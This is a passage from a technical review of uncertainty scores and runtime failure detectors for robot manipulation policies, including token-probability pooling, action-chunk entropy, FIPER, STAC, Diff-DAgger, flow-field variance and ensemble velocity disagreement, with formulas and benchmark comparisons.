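| Window and both weightings, tuned | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The window accounts for most of the gain on every suite. The search always gave the gripper the highest possible weight, which makes sense because many failures happen while grasping or releasing. The case for weighting reversals more heavily is weaker, because on Object and Goal the search gave them less weight than steady motion, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

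With the settings tuned on Spatial, the score reached 0.78 on Object, 0.82 on Goal and 0.72 on LIBERO-10. The 0.72 is a better guide to performance on new tasks than 0.84, but even 0.72 may overstate how well the method would work as a live alarm. Tang and colleagues score complete rollouts, and failed rollouts tend to be longer, so they have more windows in which a high maximum could occur. Length probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the plain maximum has the same advantage and still scored lower than the average.

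### Learning to read the probabilities

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues replaced fixed pooling with a small recurrent network, which reads the token probabilities step by step and predicts whether the rollout will succeed. The obvious way to train it is to compare every prediction with the final outcome. But if a robot drops a cup at the last moment, this labels all the sound steps before the drop as failure. Their method, temporal-difference calibration, compares each prediction with the next one, and only the last with the outcome. For a rollout of $T$ steps with outcome $y$, the loss is

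$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T) - y\big)^2,$$

where $h_t$ is everything the network has read up to step $t$. While learning, the network treats the next prediction as a fixed target. They proved that the predictor with the lowest expected Brier score at each step is the policy's value function, which in this setting is the probability of success given what has happened so far. Reinforcement learning has long used temporal differences to estimate such functions.

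These are the AUROCs on unseen tasks:

| Policy and setting | Best simple token score | Network trained on final outcomes | Network trained on temporal differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| pi0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| pi0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

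OpenVLA's probabilities therefore contain information about failure on LIBERO-10, even though the usual summaries lose it. Most of the improvement there comes from training on labeled rollouts. The temporal-difference loss adds little there but matters much more for UniVLA. The network also doesn't transfer between robots. After training on OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 rollouts, it had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the WidowX arm.

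Godwin instead changed the probabilities. He paired moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task and fine-tuned OpenVLA to be more confident in the successful one. The AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.73 with the same summary of the token probabilities. But changing the probabilities can change the robot's actions, and the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. An external network is the safer choice because it reached a similar AUROC for OpenVLA on the same suite without changing the policy.

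### When confident rollouts succeed

*Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger link between confidence and success in a version of OpenVLA-OFT that does output its actions as tokens. Confidence was measured as the average log probability of the actions in a rollout. Across 2,000 rollouts, those with higher confidence succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.58 on the Spatial suite.

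They then used confidence to train the policy without success labels. The policy attempts each instruction eight times, and the most confident attempt becomes a temporary expert. The algorithm rewards the other attempts for moving similarly to this expert and to the best ones from earlier rounds. Average success on LIBERO rose from 91.0% to 97.2%, and the correlation on Spatial rose to 0.86 during training.

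Differences between the suites explain part of the conflict with the near-chance results. Tang and colleagues also found that average entropy worked well on Spatial, with an AUROC of 0.85, and most of the poor results come from LIBERO-10. But the suite can't explain all of it, because Chen and colleagues saw a positive trend on LIBERO-10 too, even with a policy that succeeded only about 17% of the time.

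One possible explanation is that a single AUROC for a suite compares attempts at different tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues choose each expert from attempts at the same instruction. Suppose that on an easy task, four successes have uncertainty scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9 and one failure has 10. On a hard task, one success has a score of 1 and four failures have 2, 3, 4 and 5. The score ranks the attempts perfectly within each task, but the AUROC for all ten together is 0.36. A separate threshold for each task would fix this but would require held-out rollouts for every task.

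Random sampling may also affect what confidence measures. During training, Chen and colleagues sample actions at a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely tokens more common. If they collected the 2,000 rollouts this way, low confidence partly means that the policy happened to draw unusual actions, which can themselves cause a failure. Godwin's OpenVLA always took the most likely token, so its confidence could vary only with the situation.

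Third, the papers differ in when they measure confidence. An average over a complete rollout includes whatever happens after a mistake, when the robot may be in an unfamiliar position and its confidence low. Such an average is fine for choosing examples afterwards but comes too late for an alarm. Godwin measured confidence after 130 and 260 steps, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues stopped measuring at the length of each task's shortest rollout. None of these papers varies one factor at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

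Choosing an expert is also easier than deciding when to abstain, because only the most confident of eight attempts has to be good. When Chen and colleagues rewarded confidence directly, success on the Long suite rose from 86.5% to about 90%, then fell to around 85%. Choosing experts also failed when the starting policy was weak. A policy trained on one demonstration per task succeeded in 17.3% of its attempts at the Long suite, and their method reduced this to 11.0%. In one batch they examined, attempts that got further into the task had lower confidence than one in which the arm stopped early. That attempt had the highest confidence in the batch, so a gate based on the same score would have accepted it.

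## What can a single diffusion or flow policy say about its own confidence?

A diffusion or flow policy gives no token probabilities, but several other confidence scores need only its own weights. An engineer can sample several action chunks for the same observation and measure how much they differ, or compare each new plan with the previous one. An engineer can also add noise to a finished action and test how well the network removes it, or compute a score from the path between noise and action. Nearly all of these scores depend on how widely the policy spreads its actions, but a policy can succeed despite a wide spread or fail despite a narrow one.

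### Two good grasps and an empty spot

The simplest score is the variance among $K$ action chunks generated from different starting noise, averaged over the chunk's $H$ steps and $d$ components:

$$u = \frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}_k\big[a^{(k)}_{h,j}\big].$$

Suppose a pan has two handles 10 cm apart, and either one gives a good grasp. Here is how three policies would score, counting only the position along the line between the handles:

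| Where the policy reaches | Variance | Entropy with 1 cm bins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each handle half the time | 25 cm² | 1 bit | Succeeds |
| Always the empty spot where the pan used to be | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| Anywhere along the 10 cm, with equal probability | 8.3 cm² | 3.3 bits | Usually fails |

A gate based on variance would first reject the policy with two good grasps, which is the one that succeeds. Entropy correctly gives the aimless policy a higher uncertainty than that one. But both scores give the lowest possible uncertainty to the policy that reaches for the empty spot.

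Variance also did badly in practice. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested it on a simulated task in which two robot arms close a box, and it caught only 26% of the failures. It also did poorly on PushT, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, because the policy's actions varied a lot in both successful and failed rollouts.

### Action-chunk entropy and FIPER

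Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, replace variance with action-chunk entropy (ACE). For each future step $i$, they sort the sampled gripper positions into the cells of a grid. If $p_{i,c}$ is the share of samples in cell $c$, the score is

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_c p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}.$$

The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in successful rollouts. Treating each step separately keeps the number of cells manageable, since a single grid over whole chunks would need far more samples to fill. Even so, they sampled between 30 and 256 chunks per decision. Sampling 256 chunks with 100 denoising steps each takes 25,600 evaluations of the denoising network, although a graphics card can process the chunks in parallel.

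The full method, FIPER, adds a score for unfamiliar observations. A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network on observations from successful rollouts, and its error tends to be larger on observations that differ from them. FIPER sums each score over a window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. The reasoning is that a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and varied actions can be harmless, but the two together usually indicate failure.

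They tested this on five tasks, the last two with real robots. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures the detector flags and the share of successes it does not flag, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Task | Novelty score alone | ACE alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
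| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Adding the novelty score raised the average by 0.04, but four-fifths of that gain came from the chair task, which had only 20 test rollouts. On the three simulated tasks, with 300 to 800 test rollouts each, it added at most 0.01. Römer and colleagues also chose the window lengths and threshold type based on results from the same tasks, so the numbers are probably somewhat inflated.

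FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, which greatly reduced false alarms. It flagged 91% of failures and 35% of successes, whereas an alarm triggered by either score, with the same type of threshold, flagged every failure but also 95% of successes. However, requiring both means the novelty score can never raise an alarm by itself. If a policy always makes the robot reach for the same empty spot, its action entropy stays near zero and FIPER raises no alarm, however strange the scene looks.

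### Does the new plan agree with the old one?

Agia and colleagues compare successive plans instead. If a policy plans 16 steps and executes 8, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. When the scene develops as the policy's training would lead it to expect, the two should agree. Their score, STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), samples a batch of chunks for each plan and measures the distance between the two batches on the overlapping steps. One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

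$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\beta}.$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ come from the old plan, and $b$ and $b'$ from the new one. The similarity $k$ is close to 1 for nearly identical movements and close to 0 for very different ones. With the two handles, and $\beta$ small enough to tell them apart, the distance takes these values:

| Old plan | New plan | $D$ |
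|---|---|---|
| Either handle, half the time each | Either handle, half the time each | 0 |
| Either handle, half the time each | Left handle | 0.5 |
| Left handle | Left handle | 0 |
| Left handle | Right handle | 2 |

STAC gives no penalty to a policy that keeps both options open and a large penalty to one that keeps switching between them. A policy that settles on a handle gets a penalty of 0.5, though nothing has gone wrong. Römer and colleagues criticize STAC for this because the penalties add up in a task with many such choices.

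STAC adds up $D$ over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful rollouts. On the box-closing task, it flagged 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 94% of successes. On a real robot pushing a chair, it flagged eight of ten failures, with one false alarm in ten successes.

These were mostly failures with erratic movement. STAC flagged only 44% of the failures in which the policy kept to its plan, for example by smoothly putting an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues therefore combined it with a vision-language model that checks video of the rollout for task progress. The combination, Sentinel, flagged 93% of the failures in that test, but false alarms rose by 7 points. GPT-4o, one of the models they used, took 14 seconds on average to respond, so they relied on STAC for anything urgent.

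Adding up the distances over the whole rollout may also inflate STAC's measured accuracy, because failed rollouts usually last longer and so accumulate higher totals. Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 0.90 on PushT. On their published PushT rollouts, Römer and colleagues measured 0.71 when they summed the distances over a sliding window. They also set the thresholds differently, so rollout length may not explain the whole drop.

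### Can the network denoise its own action?

Computing the exact likelihood of an action is usually impractical for a diffusion policy, but the training loss offers a substitute. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use it to decide when a robot should ask an expert to take over. Their method takes the action chunk $a$ that the policy has just generated, adds random noise $\epsilon$ at a random level $t$, and measures how well the network $f_\theta$ predicts its training target $y$:

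$$\mathcal{L}(o,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big\| y - f_\theta\big(o,\ \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\ t\big)\Big\|^2.$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the action remains after noise is added. With suitable weights on the noise levels, this loss gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so a high loss suggests that the action is unlike the demonstrations for that observation. Diff-DAgger averages the loss over 512 random draws. Each draw needs a single network evaluation instead of a full sampling loop, so the network can process them all in one batch. The robot asks for help when the loss exceeds the 99th percentile of the training losses. In most tasks, the loss must exceed this threshold on two checks in a row.

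With two good grasps, the loss is high at high noise levels because the noise hides which handle the action was aimed at, so the network predicts something in between. At low noise levels the target handle is clear and the loss is small. The threshold is set partly from demonstrations of the two grasps, which have the same high losses, so harmless variety should cause fewer false alarms than it does when variance is the score.

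In simulation, Diff-DAgger flagged between 68% and 100% of failures, depending on the task, and left between 52% and 92% of successes unflagged. Both ends of the second range came from a pushing task. The 92% was with one expert, and the 52% was with two, one trained to turn the block clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Lee and colleagues used the 90th percentile as the threshold for the two-expert version, which would have increased alarms anyway, so the difference doesn't by itself show that variety still causes false alarms.

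Agia and colleagues tested a similar loss as a baseline. It was almost as accurate as STAC on the box-closing task (94% compared with 96%) but did worse on PushT, where the actions vary more. The score can also miss consistent mistakes, because it tests the network on its own output. A policy that reliably generates a reach toward an empty spot will probably be good at denoising that reach too.

### Uncertainty in the flow itself

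In a flow policy, a point partway along the path from noise to action is a weighted mix of the two. Paths to many different actions can pass through the same point. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (Lv, Xing and colleagues, 2026) derives how widely those actions spread without generating any of them.

If $m(x_t)$ is the average finished action for paths through $x_t$, the ideal velocity points straight at it:

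$$v(x_t,t) = \frac{m(x_t)-x_t}{1-t}.$$

When only one action is possible, nudging $x_t$ doesn't move $m$ at all. When many are possible, a nudge makes some more likely than others and moves the average. Lv and colleagues show that the derivative of $m$ is exactly $t/(1-t)^2$ times the covariance of the finished action. Writing $J$ for the matrix of derivatives $\partial v/\partial x_t$, this gives

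$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 \mid x_t) = \frac{(1-t)^2}{t}\big[I + (1-t)J\big].$$

They estimate the diagonal of $J$ with 64 random vectors, much as Grathwohl and colleagues estimate a trace, and test the result on small photographs and brain scans. The formula is exact only for the ideal velocity, so a trained network can produce a negative variance, which they replace with zero.

*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to pi0.5, computing a separate variance for each action in the chunk at $t = 0.9$, near the end of the path. The choice of $t$ matters a great deal. If the two handles are at −1 and +1, then at $t = 0.9$ the paths to them pass through points around −0.9 and +0.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a point near one center practically rules out the other handle. At $t = 0.1$ the centers are −0.1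 and +0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so both handles are still possible.

The late score therefore leaves out most of the choice between grasps. By the law of total covariance, the variance of the sampled actions equals the average variance around each path plus the variance between the paths' average endpoints. For the policy with two good grasps, nearly all of the 25 cm² is variance between paths.

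Ben-Ami and colleagues use the score to decide how many actions to execute before replanning, not whether to abstain. They compare it with *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, which makes the same decision from the entropy of 20 sampled chunks. When the instruction was to put both moka pots on the stove, the samples differed in which pot to pick up first. Entropy was much higher than on other tasks, while the flow score was only modestly higher. Both methods succeeded 75% of the time, but the flow score led to 15% fewer replanning decisions.

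The flow score was also faster than sampled entropy. On LIBERO-PRO, generating a chunk took 68 milliseconds with no uncertainty estimate, 204 with the flow score and 583 with sampled entropy. The gain in success was small, from 47.2% with a fixed number of actions to 48.7% with entropy and 49.2% with the flow score. Agia and colleagues describe STAC's overhead as negligible, but Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, prefer learned scores partly because STAC has to sample so many actions. These timings suggest that Xu and colleagues are right for a model as large as pi0.5.

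### How much does the path bend?

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, propose a score that needs no extra network evaluations. If only one action is possible, the ideal path from noise to that action is a straight line at constant speed. They measure how much the velocity changes over the $N$ sampling steps, relative to its average size:

$$\text{accel} = \frac{N\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\|v_t - v_{t-1}\|}{\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\|v_t\|}.$$

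This score also rises when there are two good grasps. With the handles at −1 and +1, an ideal path that starts at 0.5 first heads for the midpoint at 0, because both handles are still equally likely, then turns around and ends at +1. In all 12 combinations of model and benchmark that Rao and colleagues tested, the score was higher when sampled chunks differed more, with rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.83. The score can't work for a policy that samples in one step, since there is no second velocity to compare. This limitation matters if larger VLAs succeed about as often with one step, as Sujit and colleagues found.

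Rao and colleagues then compared it with other detectors on four flow-based VLAs and two benchmarks. These are the shares of failures caught with thresholds aimed at a 10% false-alarm rate:

| Score | Average of eight settings | Worst setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path bending | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| STAC | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| FIPER | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
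| Diff-DAgger loss | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| *SAFE*, trained on labeled rollouts | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

STAC's worst result came from a policy that executed each chunk to the end before replanning, which left no overlapping steps to compare. FIPER did no better on average than ACE alone, so its novelty score added nothing overall. The comparison somewhat favors the score that needs no extra sampling, because Rao and colleagues limited the sampling methods to 32 draws per decision. STAC originally used up to 256, and Diff-DAgger used 512. The limit is realistic for a robot that has to act quickly, but it means the table doesn't show the sampling methods at their best.

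### A variance output trained beside the velocity

A policy can also learn to predict its own error. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, train a VLA whose flow network outputs both a velocity $\bar v$ and a log variance $\rho$ for each component of the action. With $u$ as the target velocity, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\rho}(\bar v - u)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho.$$

A higher $\rho$ reduces the penalty for an error but adds a penalty of its own. The best value of $e^{\rho}$ is the average squared error, so the network learns how far off its velocity tends to be. While generating an action, LM-X carries this variance along the path. For a step of length $\delta$ and a predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, the update is

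$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t+\delta}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(x_t) + (\sigma\delta)^2 + 2\delta\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, v_t).$$

The final score is the average variance over the components of the finished action.

The learned variance is closely related to the formula from Lv and colleagues. The target velocity equals $(x_1 - x_t)/(1-t)$, so given $x_t$, the variance of the target velocity is the variance of the finished action divided by $(1-t)^2$. An ideal variance output and an ideal velocity field therefore contain the same information about spread. The formula works on an existing policy, while LM-X's variance output has to be part of training. But that output is fitted to actual errors, so it doesn't depend on the derivatives of an imperfect network.

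Lou and colleagues trained LM-X on over 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including more than 1,000 hours of failed attempts. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the variance identifies actions with large errors. The large-scale training raised this area from 0.49 to 0.59. Random guessing would score about the share of actions with large errors, so 0.59 isn't comparable with an AUROC. A large action error also doesn't necessarily mean the task failed. Lou and colleagues say the output doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify safety in unfamiliar conditions.

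### When spread does predict failure

Sampling from one set of weights mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, the variety that the policy has learned from its demonstrations. Lee and Har make this argument for testing disagreement between slightly different weights instead. If the argument were the whole story, sample spread should be a poor guide to failure in altered scenes. But in their own tests with pi0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, the variance of five sampled chunks often did well. These are its AUROCs:

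| Suite | Changed positions | Changed surroundings | Changed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Object | 0.484 | 0.775 | 0.948 |
| Goal | 0.848 | 0.736 | 0.856 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.849 |

The average is 0.814 with five samples and 0.806 with two. ACE averaged 0.843. On a real robot arm trained to pick up a green cup and tested with a black one, variance had an AUROC of 0.80 and ACE had 0.72, from 50 rollouts.

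Ignorance can also widen the spread of a policy's sampled actions. Training controls this spread in familiar scenes but doesn't determine it in scenes the policy has never encountered. Rao and colleagues plotted pi0.5's flow in unfamiliar situations, such as after an unexpected collision, and found sharply curved paths with widely scattered endpoints. So sample spread can reflect epistemic uncertainty, but only when the policy's ignorance happens to make its actions vary.

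LIBERO may also suit the score because its demonstrations probably show few alternative ways to do each task, which leaves little harmless variation to obscure any extra spread. The task with two moka pots is an exception. Variance did poorly on PushT, where the policy can approach the block from several directions.

Timing probably also helps separate failed rollouts from successful ones. Lee and Har score each rollout by its highest value, averaged over five decisions, which again favors failed rollouts because they are longer and have more chances to reach a high value. On the Spatial suite with changed positions, the alarm came on average 63% of the way through the failed rollouts it caught. Some of the spread may therefore appear after the mistake, when the robot is already in an unfamiliar position. The spread is still useful for calling a person to help, but less useful for preventing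 damage.

The 0.484 on the Object suite would fit a policy that keeps reaching confidently for places where objects used to be, but that can't be the whole explanation. Lee and Har show a similar mistake on the Spatial suite, where the arm puts a bowl down at the plate's old location, yet spread predicts failure very well there. They don't explain the difference.

A large spread is therefore a reasonable trigger for an alarm in tasks with few alternatives, but a small spread is weak evidence that the robot will act correctly. In one of Rao and colleagues' rollouts, the robot was told to turn off a burner but turned on a different one, and the path-bending score stayed low throughout. They trace the error to the vision-language part of the model, which misread the instruction before the flow began, so drawing more samples would probably have produced the same mistake.

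## What do ensembles and dropout become in a generative policy?

Ensembles and dropout vary a policy's weights, which can reveal a mistake that a single set of weights would repeat in every sample. If several versions of a policy fit the demonstrations equally well but generate different movements in a new scene, the demonstrations probably didn't determine what to do there. The difficulty is separating this disagreement from the variation caused by the starting noise, quickly enough that the robot doesn't have to wait.

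### From mutual information to velocity disagreement

Mutual information, the measure of disagreement for an ensemble of classifiers, can also be written without class probabilities, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\ln p - \ln q]$. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Mutual information is the average divergence between each member's distribution $p_i$ and the ensemble's average $\bar p$. In their 2026 paper on flow-based policies, Römer and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that compares members in pairs:

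$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} D(p_i\,\|\,\bar p) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} D(p_i\,\|\,p_j).$$

The bound still seems to require densities, which take a lot of compute for a flow. Their main theorem gets around this. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the ideal velocity fields of two flows with straight paths from noise to action, then

$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_s \sim p_1}\big\|u_1(x_s) - u_2(x_s)\big\|^2\, ds,$$

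where $s$ runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished action. The proof follows the divergence as the two flows develop:

1. Both flows start from the same noise, so the divergence is zero at $s = 0$.
2. It then grows at a rate equal to the average of $(u_1 - u_2)\cdot(\nabla \ln p_1 - \nabla \ln p_2)$.
3. For straight paths, the gradient of the log density depends on the velocity in a simple way, $\nabla \ln p = (s\,u - x)/(1-s)$.
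4. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels $x$ and leaves $\frac{s}{1-s}(u_1 - u_2)$, which gives the integral.

Suppose two members both predict a normally distributed gripper position with standard deviation $\sigma$, but their means are $\Delta$ apart. The integral is then $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, the KL divergence between the two distributions. With $\sigma = 1$ cm, means 2 cm apart give 2 nats and means 10 cm apart give 50. The mutual information of two members cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so the bound is very loose when members disagree strongly. This may help a gate, because the score keeps rising after mutual information has leveled off.

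The computed score is velocity-field disagreement (VFD). It follows member $i$'s path $x^{(i)}$ through $N$ solver steps and evaluates both networks at the same points:

$$u_{\text{VFD}} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\sum_{i \neq j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} \frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\big\|v_i(x^{(i)}_{\ell}) - v_j(x^{(i)}_{\ell})\big\|^2.$$

With ten steps, the weight rises from 0 at the start to 9 at $s = 0.9$. It would be infinite at $s = 1$, but the solver never evaluates the velocity there.

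Evaluating both networks at the same point removes harmless variety. Take the pan with two handles 10 cm apart, and compare VFD with the average distance between actions that two members sample independently:

| Member A | Member B | Average distance between actions | Ideal VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either handle, half the time each | Either handle, half the time each | 5 cm | 0 |
| Always the left handle | Always the right handle | 10 cm | Large |
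| Always the empty spot where the pan used to be | The same empty spot | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes a weakness that VFD shares with every disagreement score. Training the ensemble members from scratch would take far too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same demonstrations, shuffled differently. This makes the weakness a real risk here, because both members can inherit the same flaw.

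### Does disagreement track failure?

Römer and colleagues first checked whether VFD is higher on tasks where the policy succeeds less often. They scored the opening observations of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite and computed the rank correlation between each task's average uncertainty and its failure rate, repeating this over 15 rounds of fine-tuning. Higher is better:

| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
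|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian entropy across members (GU) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Distance between sampled actions | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Action-chunk entropy, one policy | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

X-VLA is another flow-based VLA, and FastWAM is a six-billion-parameter policy built on a video model. GU, which Metod Jazbec and colleagues proposed in 2025 for diffusion models, gives every ensemble member the same starting noise, treats their final outputs as draws from a normal distribution, and computes the entropy of that distribution. GU does worse than VFD on X-VLA, but the gap is small enough to be random variation.

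Token entropy had a correlation of only 0.10 on SmolVLA. But SmolVLA does not output action tokens, so this was the entropy of its language backbone when predicting the input prompt. The result is not evidence for or against scores based on action tokens.

VFD would probably score lower than 0.71 on a new set of tasks. Römer and colleagues put three of the ten tasks in the initial training data so that the policy would start with uneven skills. A score could therefore do fairly well by distinguishing the tasks the policy was trained on from the others.

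Data collection experiments give better evidence that VFD measures epistemic uncertainty. If high disagreement comes from missing data, demonstrations collected where disagreement is high should help most. Römer and colleagues tested this on three real tasks. After 150 new demonstrations, average success was 47% when VFD guided collection and 39% when collection was random. In simulation with SmolVLA, success over the last three rounds was 66% with VFD, 61% with GU and 53% with random collection.

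DECU, an earlier ensemble score, did badly in the correlation test, with 0.06 on X-VLA and 0.03 on FastWAM. Lucas Berry and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for ensembles of image-generating diffusion models. In the version for flow policies, one member carries the sample almost to the end, to $s = 0.995$, and then all members predict a velocity from that point. If $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between two of these velocities, the score is

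$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} e^{-D_{ij}}\Big).$$

By $s = 0.995$ the action is almost fully generated, so the ensemble members can no longer disagree about which handle to grasp. The score also cannot exceed $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of members. With two members the limit is 0.693, and the score already reaches 0.686 at a squared distance of 5, so large disagreements all get nearly the same score.

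DECU can still detect failures during a rollout. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with VFD on three tasks from robomimic, a simulated manipulation benchmark, using two independently trained policies for each. Average balanced accuracy was 0.825 for DECU and 0.831 for VFD. Detecting that a rollout is going wrong is a different problem from predicting which task is hard from its first image, and a score can do well at one and fail at the other.

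### VFD as a live alarm

Römer and colleagues also tested VFD during rollouts, setting its thresholds from successful rollouts only. Its balanced accuracy was 64% on PushT, 79% on LIBERO-Plus and 73% on a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. The average of 72% was 8 points above the next-best method, which measures how unusual the observation is. Most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% for that method. This and the balanced accuracy imply that VFD caught about 63% of failures, so a robot that relied on it alone would continue through more than a third of them.

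The low PushT result makes sense. The scenes there resemble the training data, so many failures probably come from a weak policy (it succeeded 20% of the time) rather than from anything new in the scene.

An ensemble sounds too slow for a robot, but the acting policy already computes its own path to generate an action. The live version of VFD evaluates the other member at only four points along that path, for a batch of eight starting noises. On SmolVLA, which takes 170 ms to generate a chunk by itself, the real-robot results were:

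| What the policy is compared with | Points on the path | Starting noises | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other members | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| One other member | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| One other member | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| A noisy copy of itself | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

In the main setting, which uses one other ensemble member, each decision takes about one and a half times as long. The second member also has to fit in memory, which is easy for SmolVLA, which has 550 million parameters, and harder for a model ten times larger.

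The method in the last row needs no second training run. Römer and colleagues added random noise once to every weight matrix in the policy and used the result as the second member. They searched over noise strengths and report the best, so 0.68 is slightly optimistic, though nearby strengths did almost as well. When they perturbed only the part of the network that generates actions, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.62. Much of the useful disagreement apparently comes from how the vision-language part processes the scene.

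### Why dropout doesn't transfer

Monte Carlo dropout also gets its variation from one set of weights, but many pretrained VLAs were trained without dropout, so Lee and Har looked for another way to vary the weights.

To see why training with dropout matters, suppose a unit adds two inputs, 10 and −9.9, to get 0.1. Dropout removes each input 10% of the time and scales up the rest to compensate. In 18% of passes only one input survives, and the sum comes out as 11.1 or −11. During training with dropout, such swings would raise the loss, so the network would learn not to depend on large terms that cancel. Training without dropout doesn't penalize these terms, so the network's output under dropout can swing as much in a familiar scene as in a strange one.

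However, *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) switched dropout on in regression networks that had trained without it, and found this competitive with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, provided the uncertainty was suitably rescaled. The tests used small standard datasets and crowd counting. Rescaling by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so it can't improve a gate. It is an open question whether injected dropout would rank a robot's rollouts well.

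A limited search of preprints found no study that ran test-time dropout on a diffusion policy or a VLA. Römer and colleagues mention it as an option but leave it out of their comparisons. None of the eight uncertainty metrics that Valle and colleagues tested on VLAs uses dropout either. One of them, execution variability, measures how much the actions vary when inference is repeated on identical inputs. Valle and colleagues call this a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but the weights stay the same in every repeat. In a flow policy, the variation comes from the starting noise.

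### Perturbing the weights instead

The nearest working substitute for dropout is perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), from Lee and Har. It changes selected weight matrices slightly and measures how much the action changes. For a pretrained matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, version $k$ is

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\top},$$

where $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are tall, thin matrices of random normal numbers, each with 64 columns. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$ but takes far less memory to store. In pi0.5, Lee and Har perturb one matrix in every layer of the vision-language part except the first layer, and leave the action generator alone.

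The original policy and four perturbed versions each generate an action chunk from the same starting noise. The score is the variance among the five chunks, averaged over time steps and action components. The robot executes only the original policy's chunk. Each perturbation stays fixed for the whole rollout, so each perturbed version is a single, consistent alternative policy.

Fixing the noise doesn't completely remove harmless variety. If the starting noise is near the boundary between values that lead to different handles, a tiny change in the weights can switch the finished action from one handle to the other. PFD would then give a large variance even though both versions can produce both grasps. VFD is less affected because it compares velocities at a shared point, and a tiny change in the weights changes those only slightly.

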